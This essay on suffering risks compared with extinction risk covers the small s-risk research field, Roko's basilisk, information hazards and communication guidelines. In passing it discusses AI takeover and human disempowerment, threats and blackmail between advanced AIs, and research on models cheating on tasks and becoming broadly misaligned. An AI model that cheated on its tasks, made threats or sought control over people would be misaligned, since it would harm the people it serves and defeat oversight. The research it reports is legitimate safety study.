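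Millwood replies that preventing extinction now matters so much only if the risk later falls and stays extremely low. Otherwise, we only delay extinction. If every later century brought a 10 per cent chance of extinction, getting through this one would gain humanity about ten more centuries on average, far short of the billions of years in Bostrom's argument. People who expect the risk to fall usually point to space settlement, because a disaster on one planet would be unlikely to reach all the others. But Millwood notes that settlement could preserve ideas and social structures in the same way. If so, people who rely on lock-in to reduce s-risks assume little more than people who work on extinction. Settlement might still prevent extinction without preserving values, because scattered settlements could all survive while their values changed beyond recognition.

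In the same discussion, MacAskill argues that AI safety has always been about who guides the long-term future rather than whether there will be one, because he thinks an AI that disempowered humanity would almost certainly spread into space itself. He gives a less than 1 per cent chance that an event by 2100 will stop Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars. He puts the chance of an event that meaningfully changes the long-term value of civilisation above 50 per cent, though he thinks one with predictable effects is less likely.

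If he is right, the longtermist case for AI safety already concerns the quality of the future, so moving to s-risks is a smaller step than the train image suggests, though not an automatic one. At a summit in February 2026, MacAskill asked participants to rank nine causes, with no separate entry for astronomical suffering. The 16 who answered put AI-enabled concentration of human power first and misaligned AI second.

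### Where the two aims agree and conflict

People who disagree about the value of survival can support much of the same work. The shared priorities in *Common ground for longtermists* (Baumann, 2020) include preventing war between great powers, keeping malevolent people out of power, preventing a permanent global dictatorship, and making AI safer. War between great powers raises the risk of extinction as well as s-risks. *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction* compares such shared problems to medical risk factors, which make a patient more prone to many diseases.

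Some of this agreement is superficial. Baumann expects longtermists to agree on promoting better values, such as concern for all sentient beings. Knutsson also recommends moral improvement, but the traits he hopes for include contentment, by which he means thinking that there are already enough people and that a planet without sentient life is fine as it is. He expects this to weaken the drive to create more beings and more pleasure. Someone who wants a vast, flourishing civilisation would consider that a change for the worse.

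The two aims conflict most clearly over measures that mainly ensure somebody survives. A shelter that allowed a few thousand people to rebuild after a nuclear war would be extremely valuable to anyone who thinks extinction is the greatest possible loss. Gloor worried that a second civilisation might be harsher, so he thought that making recovery more likely would be bad on downside-focused values if it had no other effect. But real projects usually have other effects. Emergency food supplies, for example, might mostly help survivors rebuild faster and from a better starting point, which he thought could be less dangerous.

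Rapid space settlement divides people in a similar way. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to the critic Phil Torres, accepts that any strategy for humanity's future in space should consider s-risks. It also warns that people may take sceptical arguments too seriously and delay or prevent flourishing in space. But Bostrom's argument about astronomical waste implies that safety matters far more than speed, so people who want a galactic civilisation could accept a few centuries of preparation. Baumann reports that some think hasty settlement could also increase extinction risk, which would give them another reason to wait. Waiting would not satisfy those who oppose settlement altogether.

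Some other work could either increase or reduce suffering, and nobody knows which. Examples are alignment research and, if aliens might settle space in our place, preventing human extinction. Tomasik supposes that settlement guided by human values would cause 0.5 units of suffering, and alien settlement 1 unit. But human values might not end up guiding settlement from Earth, in which case it too would cause 1 unit. To illustrate, he assumes a 50 per cent chance of this, though he thinks that may well be too low. Settlement from Earth would then cause 0.75 units on average, so it reduces suffering only if the chance that aliens would otherwise take the same space is above 75 per cent. Tomasik finds it hard to be that confident. He adds that settlement from Earth might even be worse than alien settlement, since minds modelled on ours are more likely to suffer in ways we recognise.

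When it is this unclear whether an action would help or harm, Gloor often recommends going ahead with it while taking targeted measures against the possible harm. He thinks this works best if those measures would be effective when needed and more research is unlikely to settle the question. The advice suits alignment fairly well, because developers could build safeguards into the same systems. It is harder to apply to preventing a pandemic, which offers no comparable way to influence what the survivors' descendants do in space.

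### If powerful AI comes soon

The case for reducing s-risks relies on longtermism because most of the possible victims would live in the distant future. If powerful AI arrives within a few decades, some victims could be people alive today, so someone who cares only about people alive today might have reason to worry too.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only the interests of existing people. He assumes that they have an average of 40 years left to live, and that a successful superintelligence could extend this to about 1,400 by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Developing it at once would increase their life expectancy unless the chance of it killing everyone was above about 97 per cent, because a 3 per cent chance of living 1,400 years averages out to slightly more than 40 years. When he allows for safety improving over time, the best delay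 is usually less than ten years. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls this focus on people alive today very uncharacteristic of Bostrom, whose earlier work emphasised the far future.

In this simple model, the only catastrophe is death. Allowing for a fate worse than death can change the answer, even for someone who ignores future generations. Suppose, using invented figures, that superintelligence has a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone and a smaller chance of keeping people alive for 1,400 miserable years. If a miserable year is as bad as a good year is good, developing it immediately is worthwhile only if the chance of misery is below about 24 per cent. If a miserable year is 100 times as bad, that limit falls to about 0.5 per cent.

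The danger to people now alive also depends on whether they would survive an AI takeover, and forecasts made in 2026 vary widely. In his exchange with Hutchinson's readers, MacAskill gives the human species a better than even chance, perhaps 80 per cent or more, of lasting beyond 2100 if AI disempowers humanity. Sustaining the species would take a tiny share of the solar system's resources, so an AI would need only a weak motive to do it, such as nostalgia, keeping a promise or wanting to experiment on people. One commenter, Linch, expects a takeover to kill either fewer than 5 per cent of people or more than 95 per cent. Another, Tristan Katz, finds the arguments that humanity would probably die out quite compelling.

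These are personal judgements, and humanity could survive even if most people died. Those who did survive would be exposed to whatever the AI did next. MacAskill is fairly relaxed about this, since he thinks people would feel fine about having lost control in most such scenarios.

A concern limited to existing people also covers only a small part of what s-risk researchers worry about. Eight billion victims would be a tiny fraction of the populations in their scenarios, and Bostrom explicitly sets aside the moral status of digital minds. Some s-risk work, such as keeping a sadist from controlling AI, could still protect people now alive as well as those who come later, and Knutsson points out that current beings are among those who would face less risk. But someone who counts only existing people has no reason to protect digital minds that don't exist yet.

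Short timelines matter more to people who care about future beings but doubt that anyone can influence events centuries away. If the first digital minds appear by the middle of this century, as Caviola and Saad's survey suggests they might, a law or training method could protect them without having to last for centuries. The later they arrive, the longer the effects of any attempt to help them must last.

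## Why most AI safety researchers have not taken the step

Few AI safety researchers work mainly on s-risks. If digital minds could exist within decades, these researchers may be the people best placed to protect them.

### How few people work on s-risks

80,000 Hours' 2022 profile of s-risks estimated that fewer than 50 people worldwide were working explicitly on reducing them. Its *How to make a difference* puts the number working on AI alignment and control at around 1,000, and its current problem list says fewer than 10,000 people work on reducing AI risks of any kind. A September 2025 tally of AI safety organisations found about 600 full-time-equivalent staff in technical research and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work, up from about 400 in total in 2022. The tally missed many people who do safety research in universities or at companies that don't call themselves safety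 organisations.

The two organisations that focus on s-risks are small. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Team* page lists nine staff, six of them researchers, and four research affiliates. The Center for Reducing Suffering (2025) had seven people, many of them part-time. Baumann, a co-founder, put the total at about five full-time posts. Together the two organisations have about 14 posts, slightly more than 1 per cent of the 2025 tally.

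They also have little money. The Charity Commission's *Center on Long-Term Risk* entry shows that the charity spent £2.36 million in 2024, and that its income fell from £3.38 million in 2022 to £2.31 million that year. The Center for Reducing Suffering has usually spent about $125,000 a year, which one reader pointed out is one person's salary at some organisations. According to its *CRS Fundraiser 2025* (2025), all of its money comes from individual donors. Together, the two spend roughly $3.3 million a year. 80,000 Hours estimates that preventing engineered pandemics, another of its top problems, receives $1–2 billion a year, or 300 to 600 times as much.

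These figures leave out people who work on the causes of s-risks under another name. Someone trying to stop a dictator from seizing control of advanced AI may reduce s-risks without using the term. Several researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk also belong in both counts because they run experiments on misaligned language models.

### The subject's place in the field

The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours has treated s-risks as a possible priority for years without moving them to the top. In 2022, according to an EA Forum entry, it called them a "potential highest priority area", meaning that closer study might show them to be one of the world's most important problems. Its profile rates work on them "sometimes recommended". *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) places them among "emerging priorities", which the organisation considers more speculative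 for now but possibly critical as AI develops. It adds that some emerging problems could be the best choice for people particularly well placed to work on them.

S-risks are still on that second list, below core problems such as loss of control over AI, extreme concentration of power and engineered pandemics. The website's archive lists 11 items under s-risks, compared with 29 under power-seeking AI and 46 under engineered pandemics. Nine of the 11 are podcast episodes, none of which has s-risks in its title.

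Students of AI safety may also encounter s-risks only in passing. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a chapter of an AI safety textbook, ranks risks by severity as local, catastrophic or existential. It covers s-risks in an optional note, as a special class of existential risk, near a note on people losing their sense of purpose because AI does everything better. Grey and Segerie acknowledge that s-risk scenarios may seem like science fiction, but add that some researchers think they deserve consideration.

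Grouping extinction with worse outcomes makes it hard to find out what researchers believe. In a diagram by Bostrom that Grey and Segerie reproduce, the top level of severity is "crushing", which covers both death and a permanent, drastic fall in quality of life. The research group AI Impacts has asked AI researchers how likely advanced AI is to have various long-run effects, and the worst option it offered was "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". Someone who gives that option a 5 per cent chance might be thinking only of extinction, or might be including a 1 per cent chance of something worse.

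No one appears to have surveyed AI safety researchers on how likely they think s-risks are or how they rank these risks against extinction. Explanations of why researchers haven't taken the step therefore rely on what a few organisations have written and on the impressions of people who know the field.

### Reasons that people state

80,000 Hours gives the clearest explanation in its profile of s-risks. It ranks them below its top problems because it guesses that they are much less likely than human extinction and because it knows of fewer good opportunities to work on them.

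The first reason depends on how the profile defines s-risks. 80,000 Hours thinks the future could well contain vastly more suffering than Earth has seen so far, especially if there are far more individuals. That would count as an s-risk under the older definition. 80,000 Hours gives a very low probability only to outcomes worse than extinction. People who weigh suffering against happiness differently will disagree about which outcomes those are, so even this apparently factual reason depends partly on values. 80,000 Hours suggests that s-risks might be unlikely because agents generally seek happiness and avoid suffering, but adds that it is unclear whether life has continually improved over history.

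People who put s-risks first largely agree with the second reason, that useful work is hard to find. Gloor wrote in 2023 that finding it seems to require forecasts far beyond what research on forecasting supports, though he thought that influencing the goals of the first powerful AI systems could reduce the need for such forecasts.

Uncertainty alone can't explain why 80,000 Hours ranks s-risks where it does. The organisation says one of the main factors behind its ranking is its openness to problems where nobody is sure what to do. It also ranks AI-enabled seizures of power near the top, although it says only a handful of people work on them. A new and speculative field can therefore rank highly if the danger seems likely enough and useful work seems possible.

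A third stated reason is that alignment research already takes care of s-risks. Gloor says he has sometimes heard this, but nobody has measured how common the belief is. 80,000 Hours doesn't fully share it. Its profile says that only some of the AI safety work it recommends seems directly relevant to s-risks, such as research on how AI systems interact with each other and on preventing design mistakes from having extremely bad results. People also dispute whether alignment lowers the risk at all, because of near misses.

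Differences in values probably explain a good deal, although the evidence is indirect. The Center on Long-Term Risk says on its *About us* page that large amounts of happiness cannot easily outweigh extreme suffering. 80,000 Hours lists the scale of existential risks and the importance of future generations among the main factors behind its ranking, but does not list any extra weight for suffering. Nobody seems to have measured AI safety researchers' exchange rates. If they judged imaginary worlds as members of the public did in Caviola and colleagues' experiments, a typical researcher's rate would be well below 11, the rate at which s-risks took priority in the original calculation.

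The last reason is urgency. 80,000 Hours thinks that AI could match humans at most tasks by 2030, and that AI and pandemics would plausibly remain the top problems even for someone who cared only about people alive today. Grey and Segerie report that in a summer 2025 index of AI companies' safety efforts, no company scored above a D for planning against existential risks. A researcher who sees how unprepared the companies are might decide to work on preventing extinction now and leave everything else until later.

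This is a good reason to postpone work on s-risks that future people could still prevent, such as those caused by indifference in a society that remains under human control. But if an AI takes over and its goals never change, the chance to influence how much suffering it causes ends when the chance to prevent the takeover ends, so work on s-risks from such an AI is as urgent as work on preventing the takeover.

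### Reasons that people may not state

People may also have motives they don't mention or notice. Such motives are hard to test, and an advocate of the step could attribute almost any disagreement to fear or self-interest.

Researchers may avoid the subject because extreme suffering is so unpleasant to think about, but this is conjecture. Gloor says that people sometimes reject suffering-focused views because they seem bleak or obviously wrong. He thinks these people are consulting their considered goals, which, like his own, include more than avoiding suffering. He finds suffering-focused views more plausible as accounts of immediate, impulsive motivation. This may help explain a disagreement about ethics, but it doesn't show that anyone is avoiding the topic. AI safety researchers already work on the possibility that everyone will die, so they can't be averse to all grim subjects, though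 torture may still repel them more than death does.

Self-interest is another possible explanation. A takeover by AI could kill researchers and their families, whereas most victims of an s-risk would be beings who don't exist yet. But concern for the eight billion people now alive leads to the same choice, and is a good moral reason for it. Nobody seems to have studied what researchers do when protecting themselves conflicts with protecting others, which is what it would take to distinguish the two motives.

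There is slightly more evidence about reputation. Gloor says that he and his former colleagues changed the definition of s-risks partly because of how the old one sounded to other longtermists. The old definition could have applied to a galaxy-wide utopia where people occasionally had headaches, which might have suggested that they wanted to prevent it. They had never meant this, but they received a lot of feedback about it over the years. A researcher might reasonably have worried about being associated with such a view.

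The field's main institutions don't treat astronomical suffering as a taboo subject. 80,000 Hours publicly lists it, and Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund have both funded the Center on Long-Term Risk. Individual researchers might still fear for their reputations, but there is no direct evidence of how many do.

The shortage of jobs and mentors is the best documented of these explanations. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which trains people in s-risk research through a summer fellowship, lists 65 fellows from 2020 to 2026, three of whom are now among its nine staff. In 2025 it received a record number of applications but took only four fellows, because it wanted to choose carefully and mentor them well. Staff departures had also forced it to cut back its work building a community of researchers. It took eight fellows in 2026, but one researcher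 hired from the 2025 group has been away since May working with another organisation's alignment team, and may stay there permanently.

The Center for Reducing Suffering can hire even fewer people. Its 2026 fundraising target of $200,000 would pay for the equivalent of three full-time staff. Someone who decided that s-risks should come first would have very few employers to choose from, while alignment research has hundreds of posts. The record number of applications suggests that there are more interested people than places, although some applicants may mainly have wanted a way into AI safety.

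Alignment researchers who already have jobs rarely add s-risks to their work. A lack of jobs doesn't explain this, because they could stay with their employers and look for a safeguard against the worst outcomes in the systems they already study.

### Gloor's appeal to alignment researchers

In 2023, Gloor warned these researchers not to assume that the small group working on s-risks was already doing all the necessary work. He argued that the people who first worked on s-risks had joined because of their moral views, so there was no reason to expect them to be especially good at finding solutions. The most promising ways to reduce AI-related s-risks often depend on how advanced systems will be designed and trained, which alignment researchers know more about.

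He was thinking of researchers who like to consider how the future might unfold and how their own work could affect it, rather than those absorbed in a single technical problem. They didn't have to accept suffering-focused ethics or give up alignment. He mainly wanted them to watch for opportunities as it became clearer what powerful AI would look like. Some of his suggestions were to:

- train early systems to consider only the near future, or keep them from modelling distant superintelligences;
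- prevent powerful AI systems from acquiring malevolent traits;
- avoid creating powerful, goal-driven systems that have little to lose;
- help different AI systems to coordinate if several become powerful at once.

Gloor also replied to people who think alignment research makes this work unnecessary. He argued that even someone who expects alignment to fail could steer misaligned AI away from the features most likely to cause suffering. He also expects alignment research to affect s-risks less than measures designed to reduce them, because its effect is indirect and could raise or lower the risks.

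Gloor described his claim as one about comparative advantage, which depends on both what people are good at and what they give up. Suppose that in a year an alignment researcher could do either 10 units of alignment work or 4 units of s-risk work, while an s-risk researcher could do 2 units of either. The alignment researcher is twice as good at s-risk work, but gives up 2.5 units of alignment work for each unit of it. The s-risk researcher gives up only one, and so has the comparative advantage in s-risk work. Gloor acknowledged that the answer depends on what each person gives up, as well as on their motivation and values. His case is strongest for alignment researchers who can spot a useful safeguard during their ordinary work, because they give up almost nothing.

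He acknowledged that he might be asking too early. Alignment research was hard to do well until it became clear that current methods of machine learning might lead fairly directly to human-level AI. Safeguards against s-risks might also have to wait until people know more about the systems involved.

There is no record of how many researchers took up Gloor's appeal. The most visible change is that s-risk researchers have instead moved towards alignment. When Gloor wrote, the Center on Long-Term Risk had only recently begun to work with language models, and he thought s-risk researchers still knew much less about them than alignment researchers did. Four of the Center's six researchers now do experimental work. In the first half of 2026, the Center also led three projects with 15 trainees in a mentoring programme. The subjects included how models behave in situations unlike their training.

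The Center on Long-Term Risk reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and many others followed up on its joint work on emergent misalignment. Anthropic also found that inoculation prompting prevented models from cheating on their tasks and becoming more broadly misaligned as a result. The Center doesn't attribute any of this to Gloor's appeal, and the companies need not share the Center's priorities, since any developer has ordinary commercial and safety reasons for not wanting a malicious model.

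So alignment researchers can help reduce s-risks without taking the step, at least when the work also serves their own aims. The Center's other main project, on safe Pareto improvements, has attracted less help. Few people outside the s-risk field immediately need better ways to settle conflicts between future AIs. The Center planned to run a four-week online course in August 2026, partly to find more people for this work.

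### How far the reluctance counts against the argument

Alignment researchers' opinions are most informative about the questions they study. If many of them had looked for ways to keep AI systems from becoming spiteful and found that no method's effects lasted through further training, that would be strong evidence that this kind of s-risk work is impractical. Their opinions are much weaker evidence about whether happiness can make up for agony, or what a civilisation spread across space would do.

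The strength of this evidence also depends on how many AI safety researchers have considered the argument. Suppose that one in ten has examined it carefully, and that it would persuade half of those people if it were strong but only a tenth if it were weak. Then 5 per cent of the field would accept a strong argument and 1 per cent a weak one. Fifty s-risk researchers for every 1,000 people in alignment and control would be 5 per cent, while the two organisations' 14 posts come to just over 1 per cent of the 2025 tally, so the counts are consistent with either a strong or a weak argument. If everyone in the field had examined the argument carefully, the same figures would be much stronger evidence against it.

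These percentages are invented, and accepting an argument is different from changing jobs because of it. A researcher could put s-risks first and still work on alignment because it suits their skills, or because they think alignment work is the best way to reduce s-risks. Another might want the field to spend twenty times as much on s-risks while still thinking that extinction matters more.

A thousand AI safety researchers have not each judged the question independently. People enter AI safety partly because they already worry about extinction, just as people joined the s-risk organisations because they already cared especially about suffering. AI safety researchers also learn from the same sources. 80,000 Hours bases its ranking of problems mainly on research and advice from people working on effective altruism, AI and existential risk, and many of the same people may then use that ranking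 to decide what to work on.

The judgement of 80,000 Hours carries more weight than silence would, because it has considered s-risks and explained why it ranks them lower. But it also says the subject is so neglected that it's hard to know how likely s-risks are. The lack of good opportunities, its other reason, could be partly a result of the same neglect, since a field with fewer than 50 people will have found fewer useful projects than one with a thousand. More researchers might find good opportunities, or they might confirm that there is little anyone can do yet.

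## Information hazards, distress and how to discuss worst cases

Some people who worry about s-risks have deliberately limited what they say about them in public because they fear that discussing the worst futures could do harm. Their restraint may be one reason the field has stayed small. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A frightening but false argument therefore doesn't strictly meet the definition, though it can still hurt people who believe it.

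Discussing s-risks might do harm in four ways:

- someone willing to make threats might learn from the discussion;
- readers might become severely distressed;
- people who work on the subject might lose their reputations;
- someone might use pessimism about the future to justify violence.

### Giving ideas to someone who would make threats

A general idea can be dangerous without any details. Bostrom gives the example of the idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. Drawing attention to an idea can also be dangerous, even if it is already public. An adversary has countless ways of doing harm to search through, and may look more closely at viruses after seeing experts concentrate on defending against them.

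S-risk researchers worry about threats to create suffering unless a compassionate person or AI hands something over. Describing such threats in general terms reveals little, because hostage-takers have always made them. Nobody is known to be able to create suffering digital minds today, and an AI advanced enough to do so would hardly need to read about extortion to think of it. Detailed advice on making these threats credible would be more dangerous, and most readers would gain nothing from it. But researchers can't design safeguards such as surrogate goals without roughly describing the threats they address.

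Knowledge can also make the target of a threat more vulnerable. Bostrom points out that blackmail works only on someone who knows about it. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who puts on a blindfold can gain an advantage, because the other driver can see that he won't know when to swerve.

### Roko's basilisk

The best-known supposed hazard of this kind is an argument that merely knowing about a possible future AI exposes a person to its threats. The user Roko posted it in July 2010 on LessWrong, a community blog founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky. LessWrong's *Roko's Basilisk* gives the site's account of what happened.

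Roko imagined an AI built to carry out what humanity would want after long reflection. Such an AI would do so much good that it would want people to create it as soon as possible. It might therefore have committed itself to punishing anyone who knew about existential risks but didn't give all their spare income to reducing them. Its main targets would be people who had foreseen the punishment, since the threat could influence only them. The argument is called Roko's basilisk, after a legendary reptile that kills with a glance. Roko concluded that nobody should build an AI of this kind, not that readers should obey the threat.

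A future AI can't cause anything in the past, so the argument relied on an idea from decision theory, the study of rational choice. Suppose two players can each cooperate or betray the other. Each gets $10 if both cooperate and $1 if both betray. If only one betrays, that player gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Betrayal pays more whatever the other player does. But someone playing against an exact copy of themselves knows that both will choose alike, so some theories, including one of Yudkowsky's, recommend cooperating. Roko thought that a person who could accurately predict a future AI would be in a similar position, because the AI's policy on punishment could affect that person's choice through the prediction, before the AI existed.

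Yudkowsky replied angrily, partly in capital letters, and called Roko an idiot. He wrote that thinking in enough detail about superintelligences blackmailing people was the only thing that could give them a motive to carry out their threats. He deleted the post, saying he wanted to spare people nightmares and avoid creating such a motive. He also deleted the comments and banned the topic.

The ban made the argument famous. A few months later, an anonymous editor on another website wrote that LessWrong's users believed in an idea so horrible that the site had to censor it. RationalWiki, a site that covered LessWrong critically, was the main source on the affair for several years. In 2014 the webcomic *xkcd* mentioned the basilisk, and the magazine *Slate* called it "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". In 2018 a joke about it brought Elon Musk and the singer Grimes together.

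According to LessWrong, most users had rejected the argument from the start, but the ban prevented them from saying so there. LessWrong has an interest in telling the story this way, and the ban makes it hard to check how many people were convinced. Some later reports reversed Roko's conclusion and presented the argument as a reason to help build the AI.

The ban lasted about five years. By October 2015 the site had published its own explanation and allowed discussion again, though moderators could still delete low-quality threads. By then Yudkowsky had called his outburst foolish. He said he had never believed Roko's version but had feared that someone might find a variant that worked. He also said readers had nothing to gain from seeing the idea.

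In a paper published the year after Roko's post, Bostrom warned that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire because secrets are alluring. His example was *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by Peter Wright that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. LessWrong draws a similar lesson from the basilisk but cautions that one very unusual case can't support strong conclusions.

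### Why the threat fails

Once the AI exists, people have already either helped to create it or not. Punishing those who didn't help would use resources without changing what they did, so the AI would gain nothing. Commenters made this objection in 2010.

Decision theories that recommend cooperating with a copy don't easily make the threat work, because they require each player to know a great deal about how the other decides. Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that nobody on Earth, including himself, knew enough about a future AI to expose themselves to its blackmail even if they tried. The AI would also prefer to bluff, since it would get the same help without spending resources on the punishment. To be sure it wasn't bluffing, people would have to understand it in enormous detail, and they have no reason to do that for a blackmailer.

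People can also remove the motive for a threat by refusing to give in. In a discussion of a different problem, Yudkowsky considers someone who demands $6 of a shared sum when $5 would be fair, and who threatens to leave both sides with nothing. He would agree with a probability slightly below five in six. The demand would then bring in slightly less than $5 on average, so the person would do better to ask for the fair $5. With the basilisk, people owe the AI nothing, so the equivalent policy is never to give in. An AI that could predict this would have no reason to threaten them. People can follow this policy without mastering decision theory, simply by ignoring the threat.

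Roko's premise is also hard to reconcile with his conclusion. Yudkowsky objected that torture and blackmail go against ordinary human values, so an AI that acted on those values wouldn't use them.

No one has formally proved that every rational agent would resist blackmail, but LessWrong notes that nobody has shown that agents following the theories Roko relied on would give in to it either. The lack of a proof is a poor reason to expect the basilisk to work, because people would have to predict a mind that doesn't exist, that mind would have to know they had done so, and it would have to punish them even though doing so would leave it worse off.

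These objections don't rule out the threats between advanced AIs described earlier, because AIs that exist at the same time could inspect each other's code and expect to meet again.

Yudkowsky explained his objections reluctantly, in case someone used them to repair the argument, and kept others to himself. The drawback is that frightened readers get little comfort from hearing that a refutation exists if nobody will explain it.

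### What is known about distress

The main evidence that the basilisk upset anyone comes from Roko. He reported that one person at the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's research organisation, was so worried that they had terrible nightmares. This is a second-hand report about one anonymous person. Roko later wrote that he wished he had never learned about the ideas involved. In 2025 the *New York Times* quoted a blogger who had come to believe that hostile AIs would torture her if she kept trying to save the world.

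These accounts make it credible that such ideas can seriously distress some people. They don't show how often this happens, or whether the ideas cause anxiety or mainly give already anxious people something to focus on.

Researchers may face a different problem, since they choose the subject but have to think about it for years. The Center on Long-Term Risk says that regularly contemplating vast suffering is often demotivating and may lead to depression. It offers this as a reason people neglect s-risks, but gives no figures on how common these effects are.

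Even if the risk to each reader is small, a ban meant to protect readers can harm more of them than it protects by drawing attention to the idea. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the basilisk seriously distresses one reader in 1,000. A forum post read by 5,000 people would distress five of them, but if banning the post brought the idea to five million people, 5,000 would be distressed. The real increase would probably be smaller, because many later readers met the basilisk as a joke or alongside a refutation.

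Studies of anxiety about AI in general are only partly relevant, because people who worry about losing their jobs or dying in a catastrophe may react differently to the idea of endless suffering. A more relevant study would give volunteers plain and vivid versions of the same argument, with and without a refutation, and ask about their sleep and worries some weeks later. Bostrom expects the wording to matter because a vivid description can trigger psychological processes that dry prose does not.

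Some authors use content warnings. The essay *Roko's Basilisk May Work on Humans* advises readers who might find it distressing to pause and return when they can think clearly. This is sensible, but the essay also says that continuing despite anxiety risks bringing about what they fear. An anxious reader could find that more frightening than no warning at all. A better warning would say what kind of material follows, make clear that readers can safely skip it, and not suggest that their fear is dangerous.

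A reader who becomes anxious can stop reading, since nobody has a duty to study worst cases. Understanding why the basilisk argument fails may help, but rereading the refutation every time the fear returns may not. Clinicians who treat obsessive worry generally discourage repeated reassurance-seeking because the relief tends not to last. Anyone whose fear persists or disrupts their sleep or work should talk to a doctor or therapist, who can treat the anxiety without settling any question about AI.

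### Reputation and violence

Working on a subject that attracts cranks can make a serious researcher look like one. Bostrom writes that this may unfairly damage researchers' reputations and lead the most able people to avoid the subject, leaving important questions unstudied.

The basilisk shows that discussing worst cases can harm reputations. Critics still cite it as evidence that LessWrong's users hold absurd beliefs, though Yudkowsky's reaction seems to have done at least as much damage as Roko's post. Peter Hurford argues that promoting several unusual ideas at once makes people less likely to take any of them seriously. Ozy Frantz replies that openly holding odd views can attract an audience willing to consider new ones. Hurford's warning applies to s-risks because they combine unusual claims about ethics, digital minds and the distant future.

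The most serious fear is that someone will conclude that humanity's future is bad and try to prevent it by force. Vollmer, Torges and colleagues (2019), in *EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes*, made this the main reason for a set of communication guidelines. They wrote for the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), which then ran the Foundational Research Institute. They were especially concerned about people who hold three beliefs together:

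- the future will probably contain more bad than good;
- one should do whatever maximises expected value by one's own reckoning, even against common-sense rules and most other people's values;
- one should take one's own ideas literally and look for unconventional ways to act on them.

Vollmer and colleagues say that this combination greatly increases the risk of harmful action but doesn't make it inevitable. They knew of no specific cases of wrongful aggression, and s-risk writers firmly reject violence. The fear is still plausible because a single person could do great harm.

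Discouraging pessimism is less clearly the best precaution. Suppose an essay persuades 1,000 readers that the future will be bad, 1 in 50 of them also accepts the second belief, and 1 in 10 of those accepts the third. Two readers would then hold all three beliefs. Halving either the number of new pessimists or the share who accept the second belief would reduce this to one. Arguing against the second belief doesn't require anyone to stop discussing the future. It also protects against optimists who might use violence to secure a future they consider enormously valuable.

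### Guidelines, private papers and a new definition

A companion document addressed writers who focus on survival. It was the work of Nick Beckstead, then at Open Philanthropy. Beckstead (2019), in *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks*, lists endorsements from organisations including 80,000 Hours and Open Philanthropy, and from Bostrom, MacAskill, Ord and Shulman. The two documents ask for different things:

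| Subject | Writers focused on suffering | Writers focused on survival |
|---|---|---|
| The future as a whole | Discuss practical ways to reduce s-risks, preferably without arguing that the future could be bad overall | Acknowledge that a surviving civilisation might contain great suffering |
| Opposing views | Go beyond academic norms in presenting the best arguments against one's position | Point out disputed assumptions, such as that future lives will be good on average |
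| Worst cases | Use vivid descriptions only when they are essential, and put them in context | Mention ways to reduce astronomical harms when the audience is likely to be receptive |
| Conflicts with honesty | Choose honesty over cooperation | Choose truth over cooperation |

The EAF guidelines cover everything from social media posts to scholarly publications. They advise authors to imagine their least sophisticated reader and ask whether that person might conclude that causing extinction would be a good idea. Both documents also exclude from the effective altruism community anyone who commits or advocates serious violence, whatever the supposed benefits. For example, they rule out robbing a bank at gunpoint to fund a noble cause.

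Vollmer and colleagues suggest sharing riskier material privately among researchers. *Effective Altruism Foundation Plans for 2020* says EAF circulated nine internal articles and working papers to people who attended its workshops in 2019. One workshop brought together 21 AI safety and strategy researchers from organisations including OpenAI and DeepMind. Private papers can therefore reach people who can act on them, but outsiders can't check the reasoning.

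The definition of an s-risk changed partly for similar reasons. Gloor supports dropping the old definition because of how it sounded to other longtermists, and because it could cover events that weren't a sensible priority even for people who cared mainly about suffering. He worried that calling such events s-risks would make s-risks in general seem unimportant.

Vollmer and colleagues compared the planned change to the definition of existential risk, which covers only drastic losses of potential. The new definition better identifies what researchers worry about, but it partly assumes their conclusion. According to Gloor, it ensures that s-risks are always a top priority for suffering-focused longtermists, provided people can do enough about them. When a reader questioned the wording, he agreed that it wasn't rigorous enough to withstand much scrutiny but called it a useful pointer.

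### What restraint costs

Knutsson, who had worked at the Foundational Research Institute, sees the guidelines as an attempt to suppress debate. He learned of them in July 2019, when neither document was public. The same month, Open Philanthropy awarded EAF $1,000,000, and Beckstead was one of the two staff members who investigated the grant. Knutsson asked both organisations whether the grant depended on the guidelines, but neither answered. He also says that EAF told him, in essence, that he could probably get funding if he followed the guidelines.

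Knutsson describes several attempts to influence what people wrote. After a journal had accepted his paper on the world destruction argument, an EAF manager asked whether he had considered changing its title or abstract. Another manager said he might have discouraged someone from posting about the argument online if the post had used a "world destruction" framing. Knutsson says he doesn't have conclusive evidence for every problem he raises, and he doesn't accuse anyone at EAF of malice. He thinks it would be fine to ask authors to avoid inspiring extremists, but he objects to organisations using money and connections to influence which views about value people defend in public.

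EAF later published its guidelines. In the comments on *Effective Altruism Foundation Plans for 2020*, the foundation argued that under both documents, writers should acknowledge uncertainty while stating their own views honestly. It said most feedback had been positive and that balanced writing would make suffering-focused ethics more persuasive within effective altruism. It planned to review the guidelines at the end of 2020 and drop them if they worked badly.

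One reader thought the exchange was uneven because writers focused on survival only had to mention problems they should already care about, while suffering-focused writers had to present arguments against their own moral views. The reader later accepted that it might be fair anyway, because suffering-focused people gained attention for their practical concerns. But anyone who thought it important to promote suffering-focused ethics could still regard the exchange as a loss.

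Restraint also makes it harder to judge the case for prioritising s-risks. If optimists about the future publish their arguments while pessimists mostly share theirs privately, readers may mistake the pessimists' silence for agreement, and AI safety researchers may never see the strongest case for shifting their focus from extinction to astronomical suffering. Mistakes in unpublished work are harder to find, including the tendency to overestimate whichever scenario looks worst.

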